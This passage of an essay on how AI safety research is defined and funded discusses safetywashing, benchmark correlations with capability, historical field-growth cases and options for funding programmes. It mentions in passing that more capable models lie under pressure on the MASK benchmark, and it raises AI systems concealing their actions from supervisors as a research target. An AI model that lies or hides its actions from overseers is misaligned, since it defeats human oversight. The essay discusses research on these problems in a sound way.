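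They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and minus 100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

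| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used to study the supervision of stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
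| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks studied were closely tied to general capability. A company could raise its score on TruthfulQA just by training a larger model. On the last two benchmarks in the table, more capable models did worse, so a developer would need to do specific safety work to improve its scores.

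Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens in three ways: people assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe capabilities work as safety work to please grantmakers. The correlations show that safetywashing is possible, but not how often it happens. In the paper's clearest example, Google DeepMind used part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had meant that part only as a comparison.

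A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant, since people benefit from more truthful models. But a safety funder has less reason to pay for something companies will probably deliver anyway. A high correlation also doesn't always allow safetywashing. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one of its authors accepted that if scores barely differ between weak and strong models, targeted safety work could still improve those scores far more than extra capability would.

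Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety as a set of research goals that measurements can separate from general capability. This field would be very different from one restricted to catastrophe. Bias would still count, because several bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability. Scalable oversight, which many people consider essential for controlling a superintelligence, would be in doubt until someone found a better way to measure it. The boundary would also move over time, since some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured a separate quality but now mostly track capability.

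Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about safetywashing, but they blame the catastrophic definition. They think it lets developers talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on the harms their products do now. Neither definition would prevent the abuse its opponents fear.

### Later tests of the tests

Newer benchmarks show that researchers can separate some safety properties from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of about −0.6 between training compute and honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found almost no relationship between safety and general quality.

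Some established benchmarks still have the problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias test, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly.

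Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models differently. They caution that one label may cover several real qualities, so disagreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Still, the disagreement means a funder can't learn much from the label alone.

The choice of models and scoring method can also change how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when the researchers averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records that a model correctly recognised. With their first nine models, the correlation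 for safe records alone had been 0.85. On the benchmark's official score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their strongest correlations are less likely to be accidents of a small sample. But a funder could not use such correlations as a permanent test of which projects belong to AI safety. Ren and colleagues make a more modest recommendation, that anyone who creates a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. This would at least help reviewers ask whether a proposed project would achieve more than a larger model would.

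### What earlier fields did to grow

Coefficient Giving consulted history when it was first deciding how to support research on AI risk. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose examples partly because they resembled this young field. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly, and he warns that his impressions may be wrong.

Bioethics is Muehlhauser's best example of people taking over a subject under a new name. American doctors had been the presumed authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up and began to call themselves bioethicists. Foundations helped pay for their research centres, and Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from the late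 1960s through the 1970s played a major part in transforming the subject.

In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required students to take a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics, and bioethicists had already written the textbook. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that they succeeded because American doctors had left the subject open to others. European medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. The new name may have helped, but the lack of competitors seems to have mattered more. AI safety, by contrast, has many competitors, including AI ethics and cybersecurity.

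Muehlhauser's examples of failure are molecular manufacturing and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists then tried to exclude them. According to a cryonicist's history, for example, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser thinks the hostility may have slowed both fields, but allows that doubts about feasibility might be the whole explanation. (His account of nanotechnology has at least one error, since it dates the US national initiative to 2003 instead of 2000.) If he is right about the hostility, people who tell other researchers that their work isn't "real" AI safety risk making enemies unnecessarily.

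His political examples are about funding. He thinks free-market economics spread largely because its policies benefited big business and wealthy people, who could afford to promote it. American conservatives had more trouble when they set up law firms to fight for their principles in court, because the firms relied on local businessmen who tended to abandon any principle that threatened their profits. A 1980 report urged the movement to depend less on business, and conservative foundations redirected their grants accordingly.

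### How AI safety differs from these fields

Molecular manufacturing is a poor guide to how reviewers will treat AI safety. Nobody has built a molecular factory, but AI systems already exist, so a researcher worried about deception can train a small model to deceive and measure how often a monitor catches it. The comparison partly applies to research on superintelligence, because results from today's models may not carry over.

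Governments paid for most nanotechnology research in these disputes and for biodefence, so the wording of laws and official programmes mattered a great deal. But philanthropists and companies pay for much of AI safety, so legislatures' definitions matter less there and the funders' own definitions matter more. A foundation's staff can change what qualifies for a grant without a hearing or a vote.

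Leading AI companies define AI safety in their published safety policies. According to Silva, these policies mostly focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and few would require a company to act on racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Silva argues that the policies determine which tests people build, and therefore which research can get funding. This is plausible, but Silva does not show the effect in any particular grants.

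*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that these policies use "safety" to mean security. Engineers judge safety by the level of risk society will tolerate, whereas a developer's policy enforces limits the developer chose. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer safety research that improves their products. If they behave like the businessmen who backed the conservative law firms, they will readily support such research but lose interest when it threatens to delay a release.

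### Four ways to arrange the money

Funders could support research on every kind of AI harm through one programme with a broad name. The best precedent is Soviet cybernetics, an approved name that protected geneticists and others whose work had been politically dangerous. Research on loss of control might need similar protection from officials who dislike talk of doom, and Britain's AI Security Institute already funds alignment research under a name that doesn't mention it. The argument against a broad name is that other researchers could take it over, as happened to Drexler with "nanotechnology". AI safety's original researchers have more to lose than he did, because they already have funding.

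A broad programme could include an earmark for a specific problem, such as AI systems that hide their actions from supervisors. While NIH had an earmark for AIDS, AIDS researchers did not have to defend their share each time another disease attracted attention. But NIH dropped the earmark in 2015. An earmark lasts only as long as the people who control the budget want it, whether they are at a foundation or in Congress.

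Separate names would give each problem its own programme. Lin and colleagues, who want to distinguish AI safety from AI security, suggest that fear of rare but very serious events has helped turn "AI safety" into a term for almost every risk from advanced AI. Bioethics shows that people can build a field around a new name, at least when nobody else claims the subject. But separate names do not always help. Biosafety has its own name and definition but still lacks a research budget comparable to that of biodefence, and Drexler's second name, "molecular manufacturing", did little to help him. Separate programmes could also discourage the few researchers who now work across safety and ethics.

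The remaining option is to name a harm instead of a field in the call for proposals. A funder might ask for ways to detect when an AI agent is concealing its actions, and accept applications from alignment researchers, security specialists or anyone else. The nearest precedent is the British workshop on "software control of matter", which named a technical goal and led to grants without requiring applicants to believe that Drexler's factories were possible.

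As the microbiologists' letter of 2005 suggests, funding calls aimed at specific dangers can pass over basic research. Interpretability research could be passed over too, because it may help with many dangers without being the obvious answer to any of them. Loose wording is a smaller problem in these calls than it was in the gain-of-function ban, because a badly worded call mostly wastes applicants' time.

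The most promising arrangement for AI safety is probably a broad programme that reserves part of its money for neglected problems and awards it through calls that name specific harms. The rest could support basic work such as interpretability. No historical case tested this combination, but a large funder could test part of it cheaply. It could issue two calls for research on the same harm, with the same budget and reviewers, and put "AI safety" in the title of only one. Comparing the applications would show whether the name attracts different people and whether it draws more proposals for work the applicants were already doing.
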